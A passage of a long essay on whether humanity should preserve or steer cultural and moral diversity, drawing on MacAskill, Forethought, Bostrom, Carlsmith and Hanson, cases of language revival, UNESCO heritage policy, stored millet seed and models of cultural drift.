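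The long reflection is the best-known plan for making that discovery, and proposals for its length vary widely. The Global Priorities Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years, in a definition that appears in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). Hanson's *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021) quotes Toby Ord suggesting "centuries (or more)" and MacAskill suggesting perhaps a million years.

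In the meantime, MacAskill wants to cultivate cultural and political diversity, a form of generative diversity that may eventually end. In a passage of his book that Overcoming Bias quotes, he includes locking in values among the irreversible actions that should wait for the reflection.

### Would everyone agree in the end?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which MacAskill helped to write, examines whether people's views would converge on reflection. It calls the hoped-for result WAM-convergence, short for widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. This happens if, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power come to understand correctly what makes the future good and are significantly motivated to pursue it. They must also want to do good whatever the good turns out to be. Someone who fights poverty because she thinks that is best, but would continue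 even if she learned that something else was better, doesn't meet this last condition.

If WAM-convergence were certain, pluralism would hardly matter, because even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is good, coming to want it and mostly achieving it. Forethought found that a surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this.

The essay itself is sceptical. People with very different outlooks agree about health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure is good for people, and someone who thinks the good life is getting what one wants can both support a vaccination campaign. With enough technology, though, the hedonist might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any wants left, which the other would consider a disaster. People also conform to avoid being penalised. The Mormon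 Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Finally, people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their agreement now is weak evidence that they would still agree after much more of it.

Past moral progress doesn't reassure Forethought either. Much of it happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and organised. Chickens can't do this, and future engineers could design digital minds that never complain about servitude.

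Superintelligent AI advisers could correct factual errors and bad logic, which may account for a good deal of moral disagreement. But people might choose advisers who already share their outlook, as politicians do. They might also ignore good advice. Few people would stop buying their partner birthday presents, for example, even if they suspected that after countless years of reflection they could no longer justify it when a stranger needs the money more.

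Wealth also does not seem to make people pursue the good once they have satisfied their own wants. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5 per cent return, they earn $800 billion a year and donate about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of it.

The essay's main argument is about what morality is. If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't care, or so demanding that people avoid learning them. If there are none, it is hard to see what would lead everyone to the same moral views. Even two utilitarians would need to agree on exactly which experiences are best, and on which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

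That last requirement is so strict because the essay assumes that few futures are nearly as good as the best one. If many were, rough agreement would be enough. The essay also only partly supports those who want new values to keep appearing. If reflection mostly leads people to disagree more, then as new values multiply, nearly everyone will see a growing share of the world go to people they consider wrong.

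### Dividing the galaxies

Forethought places more hope in moral trade, in which people with different values make exchanges that improve the world by each side's standards. For example, if Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob might start recycling in return for Annie no longer littering. On a larger scale, people with common-sense values might take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to utilitarians, and both groups could regard the result as close to perfect.

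Sometimes the parties can do better by building something together. Suppose two groups each control half of all resources, and one values only bliss while the other values only wisdom. If they stay apart, each gets 50 per cent of what it could have achieved with all the resources. If they jointly create a society whose members are both blissful and wise, and each group considers it, say, 90 per cent as good as a society designed for that group alone, each gets 90 per cent. Two groups that each want everyone to worship its own god would remain at 50 per cent, although their values are much more alike.

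Trade would therefore let a small minority with the correct values achieve a lot, but it can fail in several ways. Two groups have little to offer each other if both want as many resources as possible for very specific and different uses. If only a few people hold power, none of them may have the correct values. A majority might ban things that a minority treasures, even if the majority doesn't care about them. Threats are a worse problem, because if Bob hates cruelty to animals and Alice is indifferent to it, she can demand resources from him by threatening to mistreat a great many animals.

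These arguments changed MacAskill's mind slightly. In *What We Owe the Future* he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it might be. He now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent.

Moral trade gives planners a reason to preserve many value systems, and to make sure their followers have real power, until the parties reach a deal. It gives them less reason to welcome new value systems afterwards. Forethought thinks superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible. If such a contract had already divided the galaxies, a culture founded later would have nothing to trade unless the original parties had set something aside for newcomers.

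### What competition rewards

The erosion argument doesn't depend on anyone finding the correct values. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Nick Bostrom argues against the belief that evolution tends to produce better forms of life. He imagines a future in which minds run on computers and can copy themselves. In one scenario, they profit by handing over one mental task after another to specialised software, until the economy is hugely productive but nobody in it is conscious. In another, they remain conscious but do nothing except work. Humour, love, dancing and art may have helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to help.

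Neither scenario needs a villain. A mind that gives up an expensive pleasure has more resources left for making copies of itself, and even a small advantage adds up. Suppose that two cultures start out equally large, and that one grows 1 per cent a year faster because its members rest less. After ten centuries it is

1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000

times as large as the other, even if nobody ever left the more restful culture. Bostrom concludes that in conditions like these the only remedy might be a worldwide policy that changes what evolution rewards. It would require what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making body at the top.

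MacAskill has a similar fear about societies. In the passages that Overcoming Bias quotes, he lists ways a culture can spread without being morally better, including conquering others, attracting immigrants, coping well in new environments and having more children. He argues that under complete laissez-faire, the ideologies that produce the greatest military power and try to eliminate their rivals would suppress all the others. He suggests international rules to keep any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law keeps a company from dominating a market.

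In a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that people often confuse. The first is like an arms race, where both sides would prefer smaller arsenals and so have a reason to reach an agreement, even if reaching one is hard. In the second, some competitors don't want an agreement. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", beings that value growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake, and might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else would fall behind, and couldn't talk the locusts out of it because they like burning galaxies. More ordinary competitors could gain an edge by being willing to lie, abandon the weak, or act without stopping to think.

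The most worrying argument against endlessly producing new cultures is that the more ways of life people try, the more likely it is that one will be ruthless and successful enough to destroy the rest. Selection can favor such a culture only if it arises, so a world that stopped at a hundred mild cultures might be safe.

There are some reasons for optimism. Locusts would need intelligence to build spaceships and solve new problems, and Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether every sufficiently intelligent mind that reflects on itself is conscious. Their world might also contain a changing variety of strategies, like an ecosystem. A commenter on the talk gives an 80 per cent chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, and so expects unrestrained locusts to reduce the future's value by about a fifth. Competition can also favour patience. Forethought points out that people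 who care about the distant future save more and might eventually own most of the world's wealth, though patient people can still have terrible values.

Carlsmith admits that choosing the opponent from all possible value systems is a little unfair, since the real future may never produce locusts. But liberal societies have done well in competition for only about a century, which is little evidence about what could beat them over the next thousand years.

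### Hanson's opposite fear

The economist Robin Hanson thinks selection among cultures has become too weak. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that a culture stays adaptive, meaning good at sustaining itself and its members, only if there is enough variety and selection to keep pace with changes in the environment and in the culture itself.

He argues that there was plenty of both three hundred years ago. The world contained hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and when war, famine or disease exposed a bad one, its neighbours soon replaced it. Since then those cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single world culture led by elites. Cultures hardly ever die now, but the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people's heroes are activists who change norms for reasons mostly unrelated to survival. He considers low fertility the most plausible sign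 of trouble, and suspects that rising mental illness and overspending on education and medicine are signs too.

The argument concerns norms that people can't easily change alone. A firm can try a new production method while its rivals keep the old one, but a couple can't change the age at which their society expects people to marry. A harmful marriage norm can therefore last until a society with a different norm does better. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* traces this to the biological claim that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them.

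Hanson calls the problem cultural drift. Drift normally means change from random copying, but he also includes predictable changes. He thinks that once life became easier, people began to slip back towards the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel and promiscuity, and less work, war, religion and childbearing.

Hanson expects the population to shrink and innovation to stop, after which small, fertile and insular groups such as the Amish will take over. A group of 400,000 that doubled every twenty years would reach about 13 billion after three centuries. But a reader of his blog calls this a naive extrapolation that would break down within decades, and the figure does depend on hardly anyone leaving and land never running short.

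In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a response to Hanson, one of his interviewers accepts that the world culture is maladapted but doubts that civilisation will collapse. The interviewer quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution and think that formal education and scientific institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI would also keep innovation going, but he doubted it would arrive in time. The interviewer thought this too pessimistic, and AI has advanced a good deal since.

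Bostrom and Hanson could both be right about different periods, since selection may be weak among human cultures today but become intense among machines later. Hanson expects human-level AIs to earn barely enough to survive, and thinks this would strengthen cultural selection if they were free to evolve their own cultures.

### Help for heretics

Hanson first proposed more generative diversity as the remedy. In *Authorized Heretics*, he predicts that evolution will eventually favour cultures that are strict with their own members but eager to help anyone who seriously wants to start another. The founders would need to have enough companions, live fairly separately, and stick with it for a while. He calls this deep multiculturalism. On The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he contrasts this openness with what the literary critic Stanley Fish called boutique multiculturalism, the attitude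 of people who think they embrace many cultures but recoil when one really differs from their own.

*Pay Pariah Cults?* goes further and proposes paying people to create and join viable cultures that differ from the dominant one. The payments would be small for unusual food or melodies and larger for unusual views on war, slavery, democracy, death or gender equality, because such views have larger consequences.

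Slavery illustrates the main difficulty, since the plantation colonies of the Americas would have had a strong claim to the subsidy. Hanson treats moral norms as guesses about what is adaptive, and he knows that few people see them that way. A defender could exclude plantations by adding Mill's rule that experiments must not injure others, but that rule is a moral standard that would need some justification other than its success in competition.

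Readers of Hanson's post also doubt the prediction. A culture that helps people leave creates its own competitors, so selection should favour cultures that keep their members. One reader replies that if one of a culture's five traits harms its survival, an offshoot that drops that trait will preserve the other four. Even if so, the leaders of the parent culture would still lose followers. Another reader expects states to suppress any deep difference over family, sex or violence. That reader's examples of old differences now disappearing include forced sex and ritual killing, which hardly anyone would want a state to allow.

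In a later post, *The End of Culture*, Hanson sets aside breaking the world into many insular units and prefers to replace accidental cultural selection with deliberate steering. People would have to learn how to manage cultures, adopt more competent forms of government, and care more about adaptation. One form of government he suggests is futarchy, his proposal to let voters choose goals and use betting markets to predict which policies will achieve them. Leaders of small groups might earn more when market odds favored their group thriving, and lose their jobs when the odds didn't. Success is far from certain, since according to *Pay Pariah Cults?*, attempts to change a company's culture take five years and fail two-thirds of the time.

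### A referee nobody can replace

Bostrom, MacAskill and now Hanson all want some kind of steering, but they disagree about who should do it. Rules that limit the size of countries need an enforcer stronger than any country. Hanson argues, in his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book, that such an enforcer is a likely source of lock-in. Competition might also make values converge in the long run, but he guesses they would converge much faster if a central body or worldwide public pressure could regulate competition. He suspects that many people want such regulation because they are sure their own values are best and fear those values would lose a fair contest. He credits MacAskill with being less sure, but thinks MacAskill overlooks how dangerous the enforcer would be.

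The same objection applies to the long reflection. For centuries, perhaps for a million years, somebody would have to stop every impatient group from settling the stars or locking in its values. An authority strong enough to do that could also stop anyone from replacing it, and it would decide when the reflection was over.

Carlsmith considers controls such as limits on reproduction, technology, military power and space travel. He compares the people who would impose them to Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him, and worries that the controls could unintentionally produce stagnation or tyranny. He still thinks the best futures require substantial limits on competition, at least from anything like locusts.

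A member of his audience suggested allowing every kind of value except the locusts'. This is probably the most attractive version of steering, since it would leave people free to create almost any culture. But the authorities would have to watch everywhere, because a single hidden group might be enough to defeat the policy, and decide which groups counted as locusts. A government could easily apply the label to a fast-growing religious minority such as the Amish, whom Hanson might see as the future.

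### Does survival show that a culture is good?

The dispute over who should steer rests on another, about what success in competition proves. A custom that has lasted is often useful in ways its followers don't understand. *The Choice Transition* gives the examples of people making cheese long before anyone knew about bacteria and obeying taboos without knowing what the taboos protected them from. A planner who abolished such customs because nobody could explain them might do serious harm.

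But a custom's survival is evidence that it helps a group to last, not that it is good for everyone it affects. Slavery lasted for thousands of years. Restrictions on speech can help a culture keep its followers by preventing them from hearing about alternatives. Survival is better evidence when people could have left and chose to stay, because their choice then partly reflects how they found the life.

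Hanson's more careful argument is that whatever people value will disappear unless they attach it to a way of life that can last. This doesn't require him to claim that whatever survives is good. He applies the argument to open inquiry, which he cares about most and thinks future cultures may discard. The argument is hard to dispute over a thousand years, but it leaves open how much people should give up to preserve what they value. A culture that saved free inquiry by abandoning everything else might no longer seem worth saving. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* also finds something circular in the argument, because on Hanson's account the wish to protect cherished values from selection is part of what makes a culture maladaptive.

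A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* thinks the quarrel stems from a difference in values. On this view, Hanson doesn't especially want the future to be good by present human standards, so he has little use for a long debate meant to make it so. This explains some of his hostility to the idea, but it doesn't answer his warning about central power, which should worry MacAskill as well. Hanson also faces a version of the question he puts to others, since people with other values will ask who has the right to make people care more about adaptation.

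### Keeping a copy

People who want to end the making of new values could still accept an archive. A civilisation that believed it had found the correct values might be wrong, and keeping records of the alternatives would use very little of a galaxy's resources. Those who fear erosion have a similar reason to record ways of life that competition is likely to destroy. They might even support a few preserved communities, provided that these didn't grow or change into rivals. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* suggests something similar for Hanson's love of truth-seeking, noting that the traditional answer, if a dark age is coming, is to build monasteries.

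The archive would then be insurance against error, as spare seeds are against a failed harvest. But a failed harvest is easier to recognize than mistaken values. People raised with one set of values, in a world where nobody was allowed to try others, might read every record in the archive and see only their ancestors' mistakes.

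## Can an archived culture be brought back to life?

An archive is much better insurance against mistaken values if later people can use it to restart a culture, not just to learn what they have lost.

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open before anyone knows whether they will want it. Suppose a record costs $1 to keep, and there is a 10 per cent chance that later people will use it to restart something worth $50 to them. The option is then worth 0.1 × $50 = $5. If people could only learn from the record, and what they learned was worth $5 to them, the same 10 per cent chance would make the option worth $0.50, which is less than the record costs to keep.

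Languages provide the best evidence, because it is fairly easy to tell whether anyone speaks one.

### Pages in a grandfather's belongings

The last speakers of Myaamia, the language of the Miami people, had died by the early 1960s. In *Reflecting on Myaamia Language Revitalization Efforts* (2026), Daryl Baldwin, a citizen of the Miami Tribe of Oklahoma, describes growing up in Ohio speaking English, in a family that had kept its ancestral names but forgotten what they meant. In his late twenties he found several pages of Myaamia among his dead grandfather's belongings. When he visited tribal elders in the early 1990s, he learned that no speakers were left.

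According to Smithsonian magazine's *How to Resurrect a Lost Language*, there were no sound recordings of the Miami language, but there were thousands of pages of documents. The Language Conservancy's *The Last, First Miami Speakers* traces the early documents to French Jesuits, who compiled dictionaries to convert the Miami. The linguist David Costa used such documents to reconstruct the language's grammar for his doctorate.

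*From the Archives* (2025), a post on the Myaamia community blog Aacimotaatiiyankwi, explains how the work is done now. A team scans the old manuscripts, types them out word for word and translates the French into English. Linguists then work out the meanings and grammar, and decide with speakers and other community members how to use the words today. By October 2024 the team's database held more than 100,000 words and phrases.

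Without waiting for the dictionary, Baldwin and his wife Karen put together a vocabulary for cooking and housework and learned it along with their children. When the children slipped into English, their parents asked them in Myaamia, "How is that said?" Evening classes for the community were harder, because Baldwin couldn't control what people spoke when they went home. In 2001, short of money and with four children, he told his colleague Julie Olds that he couldn't go on. Olds suggested approaching Miami University in Ohio, which agreed to fund one job for three years.

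That job has grown into a centre with 26 staff, and Miami University (2026) reports 145 graduates from its programme for Miami students. The number of speakers is less certain. In The World's *How Miami Tribe got its language back* (2016), Baldwin estimated that 500 people used Myaamia regularly, "even if it is just a word or two". Far fewer may be able to hold a long conversation, but Baldwin's grandchildren are growing up with the language around them.

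The words and grammar came from the documents. The teaching methods, the centre and many of the present uses are new. The pronunciation is also partly new, because there were no recordings to check it against. Baldwin calls archives the core of the effort, but the people who used them were a family, a few linguists and a tribe that had never stopped thinking of itself as Miami.

### Old deeds and a Puritan's Bible

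The Wampanoag of Massachusetts went without their language for much longer. Cultural Survival, an organisation that supports Indigenous peoples, says they had no fluent speakers for six generations, and blames colonisation, forced conversion, schooling and laws against the language. In 1993, Jessie Little Doe Baird, a Mashpee Wampanoag, started a project to restore the language. The MV Times' *The language of their ancestors* (2020) lists four Wampanoag communities that now run the project together.

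Baird had no training in linguistics, so she took a master's degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the Saturday Evening Post's *Bringing a Language Back from the Dead* (2025), she worked from land deeds, legal agreements and a Bible that the Puritan minister John Eliot translated into Wampanoag and printed in the 1660s. She also used related Algonquian languages to help her build a grammar. A culture is therefore easier to revive from an archive when related cultures also survive, even if only in written records.

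The Wampanoag had taken up writing quickly in the seventeenth century, and Baird says more of them could read and write their language than English settlers could theirs. Much of this archive therefore came from the Wampanoag themselves, who wrote for their own purposes. Neither they nor the Jesuits among the Miami were preparing for a revival. Eliot's Bible was part of an attempt to change Wampanoag life, yet it became one of the main sources for restoring the language.

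At least 500 students have taken classes, and the project pays some adults a salary to learn the language full time. Baird thinks about nine people are now fluent enough to help others learn. She raised her daughter Mae, born in 2004, as a Wampanoag speaker, which made Mae the language's first native speaker in more than a century.

Leanne Hinton, a linguist who works on reviving Native American languages, told the Post that she doesn't expect everyone in these communities to speak such languages to each other again. Even Navajo, which has far more speakers, is under heavy pressure from English. She expects a few people in each generation to become specialists and others to have chances to learn. If she is right, the revived languages will be more than records, but most community members will still live their lives in English.

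### Hebrew words and European habits

Hebrew is the usual example of a complete revival. By 2009 it was the mother tongue of most of Israel's more than five million Jews, although nobody had grown up speaking it between the second century and the nineteenth. As with the Baldwins and Baird, the first native speaker had a parent who was determined to use the language at home. He was the son of Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, the best-known campaigner for spoken Hebrew, and was born a year after his father arrived in Palestine in 1881. The language then spread through schools. A census of 1916–18 found that 61.9 per cent of Ashkenazi children in Palestine spoke it, compared with 28.5 per cent of Ashkenazi adults.

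The linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann (2009), in *Hybridity versus Revivability*, argues that these children spoke a hybrid language, which he calls Israeli, rather than revived Hebrew. Nearly all the revivalists were native Yiddish speakers who wanted to sound Semitic but carried over habits from Yiddish without noticing. In his view, the forms of Israeli, such as its words and verb endings, are mostly Hebrew, while its patterns, such as its sound system and phrase structure, are mostly European. The greeting *má nishmà* is made entirely of Hebrew words but literally means "what does one hear?", as the equivalent greetings do in Yiddish, Russian and Polish. Israelis also make words by blending two others, as English does with "smog". Their word for smog, *arpíakh*, combines the words for fog and soot.

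Zuckermann places himself between linguists who regard the language as Hebrew and a smaller group who regard it as Yiddish with Hebrew vocabulary. He finds it implausible that it is Hebrew under heavy European influence, because there was no spoken Hebrew for Yiddish to influence. A critic could reply that written Hebrew had its own grammar, which Yiddish could influence as people began to speak it. Zuckermann's stronger evidence is that so many of the differences between Israeli and the Hebrew of the Bible can be traced to languages the revivalists already spoke. The size of those differences doesn't decide the matter, since any language would have changed a great deal in seventeen centuries of daily use.

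He thinks a different group would have produced a different language from the same books. If Arabic-speaking Jews from Morocco had led the revival, he says, the result would have been much more Semitic. An archive leaves a lot undecided, and the people who use it fill the gaps with what they know from their own lives.

He admits he can't prove that every revived language must be a hybrid. But Hebrew's revivalists were exceptionally committed and had extensive documentation, so if they couldn't keep it pure, he doubts that anyone with fewer advantages could. English-speaking learners of Myaamia and Wampanoag should therefore expect to carry English patterns into those languages. The University of Adelaide's *Vital lessons for the revival of extinct and endangered languages* reports that he doesn't consider this mixing a failing.

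Hebrew is also weak evidence for what can be revived from records alone, because it never fell out of use. Jews kept praying, studying and writing in it, and sometimes spoke it with Jews from other countries. The revival restored everyday speech, but a scattered yet continuous community had kept nearly everything else.

### A treaty for things that keep changing

It is easier to continue a practice than to restart it. UNESCO had mostly documented folklore in its earlier work, but in 2003 it adopted the Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage, which is meant to keep people practising. The convention covers rituals, crafts, stories, performances and knowledge, and more than nine in ten member states have joined.

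UNESCO's *Basic Texts of the 2003 Convention* (2018) defines intangible cultural heritage in a way that is close to generative diversity. Communities pass this heritage from one generation to the next, but it is also "constantly recreated" as they respond to their surroundings and their history. A festival could therefore still qualify after its dancers had changed half the steps. Safeguarding means keeping heritage viable by teaching and reviving it as well as recording it.

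The treaty's procedures are more like those of an archive. Each state has to draw up inventories of the heritage on its territory and update them regularly. States also normally propose the entries for two international lists, one to make heritage more visible and another for heritage in urgent danger. Governments only have to "endeavour" to involve the communities. The treaty also excludes practices that conflict with human rights, so somebody has to judge which parts of a culture deserve safeguarding, much as Lévi-Strauss's institutions would have to judge which diversities were dead.

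Barbara Kirshenblatt-Gimblett, a scholar of performance and museums, criticised an earlier UNESCO list of "masterpieces" of oral and intangible heritage. According to the Library of Congress (2019), the list was launched in 2000 and an eighteen-member jury evaluated states' submissions. In *Le patrimoine immatériel et la production métaculturelle du patrimoine*, Kirshenblatt-Gimblett argues that valuing, regulating and using a practice in this way changes how the people identified with it relate to it. Particular groups produce the practice, but as world heritage it comes to belong to humanity.

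Bali provides an example, although from UNESCO's separate World Heritage List. Rice farmers there share irrigation water through associations called *subak*, and in 2012 UNESCO listed a landscape built around them. The listed terraces at Jatiluwih earn money from visitors, which has given the local *subak* a stake in tourism. In 2019 one of its former heads, Nyoman Sutama, argued that the *subak* should get at least 45 per cent of the revenue going to local institutions, because it was the focal point of the listing.

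The dispute shows that a list can give people a new reason to carry on a custom, and perhaps a reason to keep it looking the way visitors expect. If the definition is right that communities constantly recreate their heritage, they will also recreate it in response to the list. The dispute doesn't show that listing made the farming worse, and the farmers may be glad of the income.

### Guessing who will read it

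Anyone who builds an archive has to make assumptions about its users. The Heritage Futures project compared museums with other institutions that keep things for the distant future, including seed vaults, stores of frozen DNA and nuclear waste repositories. Its book, *Heritage Futures* (Harrison, DeSilvey and colleagues, 2020), describes a frozen sample of chimpanzee blood as a proxy for the animal and discusses recordings of endangered languages in the same chapter. A proxy lacks most of what it stands for, so whoever inherits it has to supply the rest.

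The archaeologist Cornelius Holtorf, who worked on the project, thinks heritage workers seldom ask which future they are preserving things for. In Farsight's interview *Heritage Futures*, he warns against presentism, the assumption that today's beliefs will remain the norm for decades or longer. He describes three strategies based on different expectations. Some people expect traditions to pass down without a break, others prepare for a collapse, and others expect gradual change, with new things replacing those that drop off heritage lists.

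The Memory of Mankind project, with which Holtorf has been involved, seems to be preparing for a collapse. It is storing text and images on ceramic in an Austrian salt mine as a gift to civilisations far in the future, and aims to include the contents of 1,000 books. Its readers might have no connection with us. Baldwin could ask elders what they remembered, and his tribe wanted the language back. A stranger who opened the salt mine would have neither advantage, and would first have to learn to read the tablets.

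Holtorf (2025), in *Culture and Heritage Matter to the World's "Future Agenda"*, adds that people a century or more from now may need landmarks that nobody appreciates today or that nobody has yet built. This is a good reason to be modest about choosing what to save. But an archive can still be useful when its makers guess wrong, as the Jesuits did about who would use their dictionaries. Wrong guesses do more harm when they constrain future people, which Holtorf calls "colonising the future". A law that obliges descendants to keep up a custom is more likely to do this than a box of papers they can ignore.

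### Millet from 1976

A crop experiment shows how something kept in storage can come to differ from the same thing kept in use. In 1976 researchers collected seed of pearl millet, Niger's main crop, from villages across the country and put it in cold storage. The following decades were dry. In 2003 researchers collected fresh seed from the same 79 villages. *Selection for Earlier Flowering Crop Associated with Climatic Variations in the Sahel* (Vigouroux, Mariac and colleagues, 2011) compares the two collections, grown side by side over three seasons.

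After 27 years, 87 per cent of the stored seed still germinated. When the researchers compared the same variety from the same village, the 2003 plants flowered 1.2 days earlier than those grown from the stored seed, were 6.6 centimetres shorter and had spikes 4.5 centimetres shorter. One gene variant linked to early flowering had risen in frequency from 9.9 to 18.3 per cent, which is more than random drift could explain. To check that storage hadn't caused the differences, the researchers grew a new generation of seed from both collections in one field, and the differences remained.

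The field crop had adapted to drought while the stored seed had stayed as it was, but old seed can still be useful. According to *Genomic footprints of selection in early-and late-flowering pearl millet landraces*, as rainfall increased from the 2000s, West African farmers kept or reintroduced late-flowering types, which they could do because somebody still had the seed.

Seeds are an imperfect comparison for cultures. A seed contains the instructions for a whole plant, and Niger's farmers had never stopped growing millet, so they knew how to grow the seed. A dictionary contains only what somebody thought to write down, and reviving a language from it takes people willing to spend years learning. Those people will also change what they learn, whereas a farmer who sows old seed gets the old plant, at least for the first season.

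### What an archive needs from the living

The language cases show that records can preserve much of a culture's material for centuries, and that people can build a living practice from it, though that practice will be partly new. Records can't supply the learners or their reason to learn. In all three cases, the learners already thought of the language as their own.

This affects what is worth paying for. Suppose, with invented figures, that a record has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, that there is a 50 per cent chance that anyone will then want to revive the culture, and a 20 per cent chance that they will have a community able to do it. The chance of a revival is

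0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 9 per cent.

Perfect storage would raise this only to 10 per cent, but doubling the chance of a capable community would raise it to 18 per cent. An archive's option value therefore depends heavily on whether later people are free to form communities and have the means to do so. An archive kept as insurance is probably worth much less if generative diversity is closed off.

Better evidence would have to include the failures. Journalists write about Baird and Baldwin because they succeeded, so these cases can't show how often revival works. Researchers could list every language that lost its last fluent speaker in, say, the century before 1960. For each one, they would record how much documentation survived, whether people still identified with the language, what money and institutions they had, and how many children have since grown up speaking it. If well-documented languages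 came back about equally often with and without a community that identified with them, records would matter more than these cases suggest. It would also help to know whether Mae's generation raises children in Wampanoag, and how much their grammar differs from that of the old deeds.

Even successful language revival would leave the insurance argument partly untested. The Miami and the Wampanoag wanted to recover languages they already valued, but people in a civilisation with mistaken values would have to take up ways of life they had been raised to reject. Modern pagans who have adapted Stonehenge to their own uses may be a closer test, since many of them grew up with other beliefs. But the builders of Stonehenge left no writing, so most of what modern pagans do there has to be new.

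## What creates new cultural variety and what destroys it

Unlike stored papers, a living culture changes even if all its members want to keep it, because each generation learns from only some of its elders, and customs that nobody happens to pick up disappear. The simplest model of this process ignores people's preferences among customs, to show how much change chance alone can cause.

### Copying at random

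*Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004) applies the neutral model from biology to culture. In the model, each of N people has one variant of some custom, such as a first name or a way of decorating pots. In every round, N newcomers replace them. Each newcomer usually copies a random person from the previous round but, with a small probability μ, invents a variant that nobody has had before.

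Copying reduces variety because some people have several imitators and others have none. In a large population, about 37 per cent of people have no imitator in a given round, so a custom that only one person keeps has about a 37 per cent chance of disappearing in that round. This is drift in the strict sense, which is narrower than Hanson's use of the term.

Innovation puts variety back. Let F be the chance that two random people share a variant. In each round, two newcomers have a 1/N chance of copying the same person, which gives them the same variant even if most people differ. A pair that would have matched has a chance of about 2μ of being split up because one of the two innovates. These effects balance when

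(1 − F)/N = 2μF, so F = 1/(1 + 2Nμ).

The effective number of variants, 1/F or 1 + 2Nμ, is the number of equally common variants that would give the same chance of a match. If one person in a thousand innovates each round, a population of 10,000 settles at 1 + 20 = 21 effective variants. At the same rate, a population of 100 settles at 1.2, so nearly everyone does the same thing. To reach 21, one in ten people in the smaller population would have to innovate every round.

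If N people copy one another at random and nobody innovates, the chance that two people differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/N each round and halves in about 0.69N rounds. If each round is a generation and a thousand years contain thirty generations, a community of 100 would lose about 26 per cent of its variety in that time, but a population of 10,000 would lose only 0.3 per cent. Chance copying is a serious threat to small communities and a minor one to the common customs of a large nation. Rare customs disappear much sooner, and so do fashions that people copy every year.

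Free copying would not reliably preserve every custom in World A, where a hundred cultures stay the same for ten centuries. Somebody would have to make sure that every custom had a successor, for instance by making each child take up a parent's trade, songs and prayers. People sometimes choose a custom because it is rare, as the Baldwins did with Myaamia. Every variant could survive without force, but only if many people made such choices.

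Bentley and colleagues compared a random-copying model with data on American first names, patents and Neolithic pottery from settlements near Bonn. In all three, a few variants were extremely common and most were rare, much as the model would produce. A sample of 6.3 million people from the 1990 US census contained 4,275 women's names and 1,219 men's. The model predicted from this ratio that the slopes of the popularity curves for baby girls' and baby boys' names would differ by 0.13, and the measured difference was 0.14.

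The fit is impressive, but other processes can produce the same pattern. Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012), in *You Name It*, found that names rise and fall in a mostly regular way, like an infection, although their overall statistics look like drift. Shennan himself later had doubts about the pottery, when he and Kandler (2013) tracked how the frequencies of decorations changed in early Neolithic Central Europe and concluded that neutral copying didn't adequately describe the changes. The neutral model is more useful as a baseline for how much variety a population would lose if nobody had any preferences.

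### Neighbours with nothing in common

People tend to listen more to those who are already like them. The political scientist Robert Axelrod built a model on this idea in 1997. He put people, or villages, on a grid and gave each a culture made up of several features, such as language, religion and dress, each with several possible traits. At every step, the model picks two neighbours. If they have the same trait for three features out of ten, they have a 30 per cent chance of interacting, and if they do, one copies a trait on which they differ. They now share four, so they are more likely to interact next time.

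Neighbours who share nothing never interact, so the grid can settle permanently into separate regions instead of everybody ending up alike. Each region is uniform inside and has nothing in common with the region next door. As in World A, the cultures last because their members have no influence on one another, but here there are no guards.

The patchwork is fragile, however. In *Global culture*, Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues (2003) occasionally changed one trait at a random site. Sooner or later, such a change gives two people on either side of a border a trait in common. They can then interact, which makes them more alike, and the border may dissolve. In simulations with 10,000 sites, repeatedly letting the grid settle and then changing a single trait eventually made the whole grid uniform.

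More frequent changes have the opposite effect, because new differences arrive before the old ones have had time to disappear. A grid with N sites takes about N ln N steps to settle after a change. For 2,500 sites this is

2,500 × ln 2,500 ≈ 19,600.

One culture takes over if random changes are much rarer than one in 19,600 steps, while variety survives if they are much more common. As in the neutral model, a larger population can keep its variety at a lower rate of change per person, because more people produce more changes. Axelrod's assumption that people copy those who resemble them matters little once there are random changes. When Klemm and colleagues dropped it, the size of the largest region depended on the rate of change in the same way.

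The variety that survives also differs from Axelrod's frozen regions. *Binary and Multivariate Stochastic Models of Consensus Formation* describes it as a state that random change keeps in motion. There are always many cultures, as in World B, but after a long time they are no longer the same ones.

Two results from these models support the case for preserving existing cultures. When Klemm and colleagues changed all of a site's traits at once, the patchwork of cultures could survive, provided that each feature had enough possible traits. A site that changes completely is less likely to break down a border between cultures than one that picks up a single foreign trait. *Another phase transition in the Axelrod model* (2016) reports that variety withstands random change when several neighbours influence a person together rather than one at a time. Someone who picks up a foreign habit by accident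 is then likely to drop it, because everyone else nearby still does things the old way.

### How much contact is too much?

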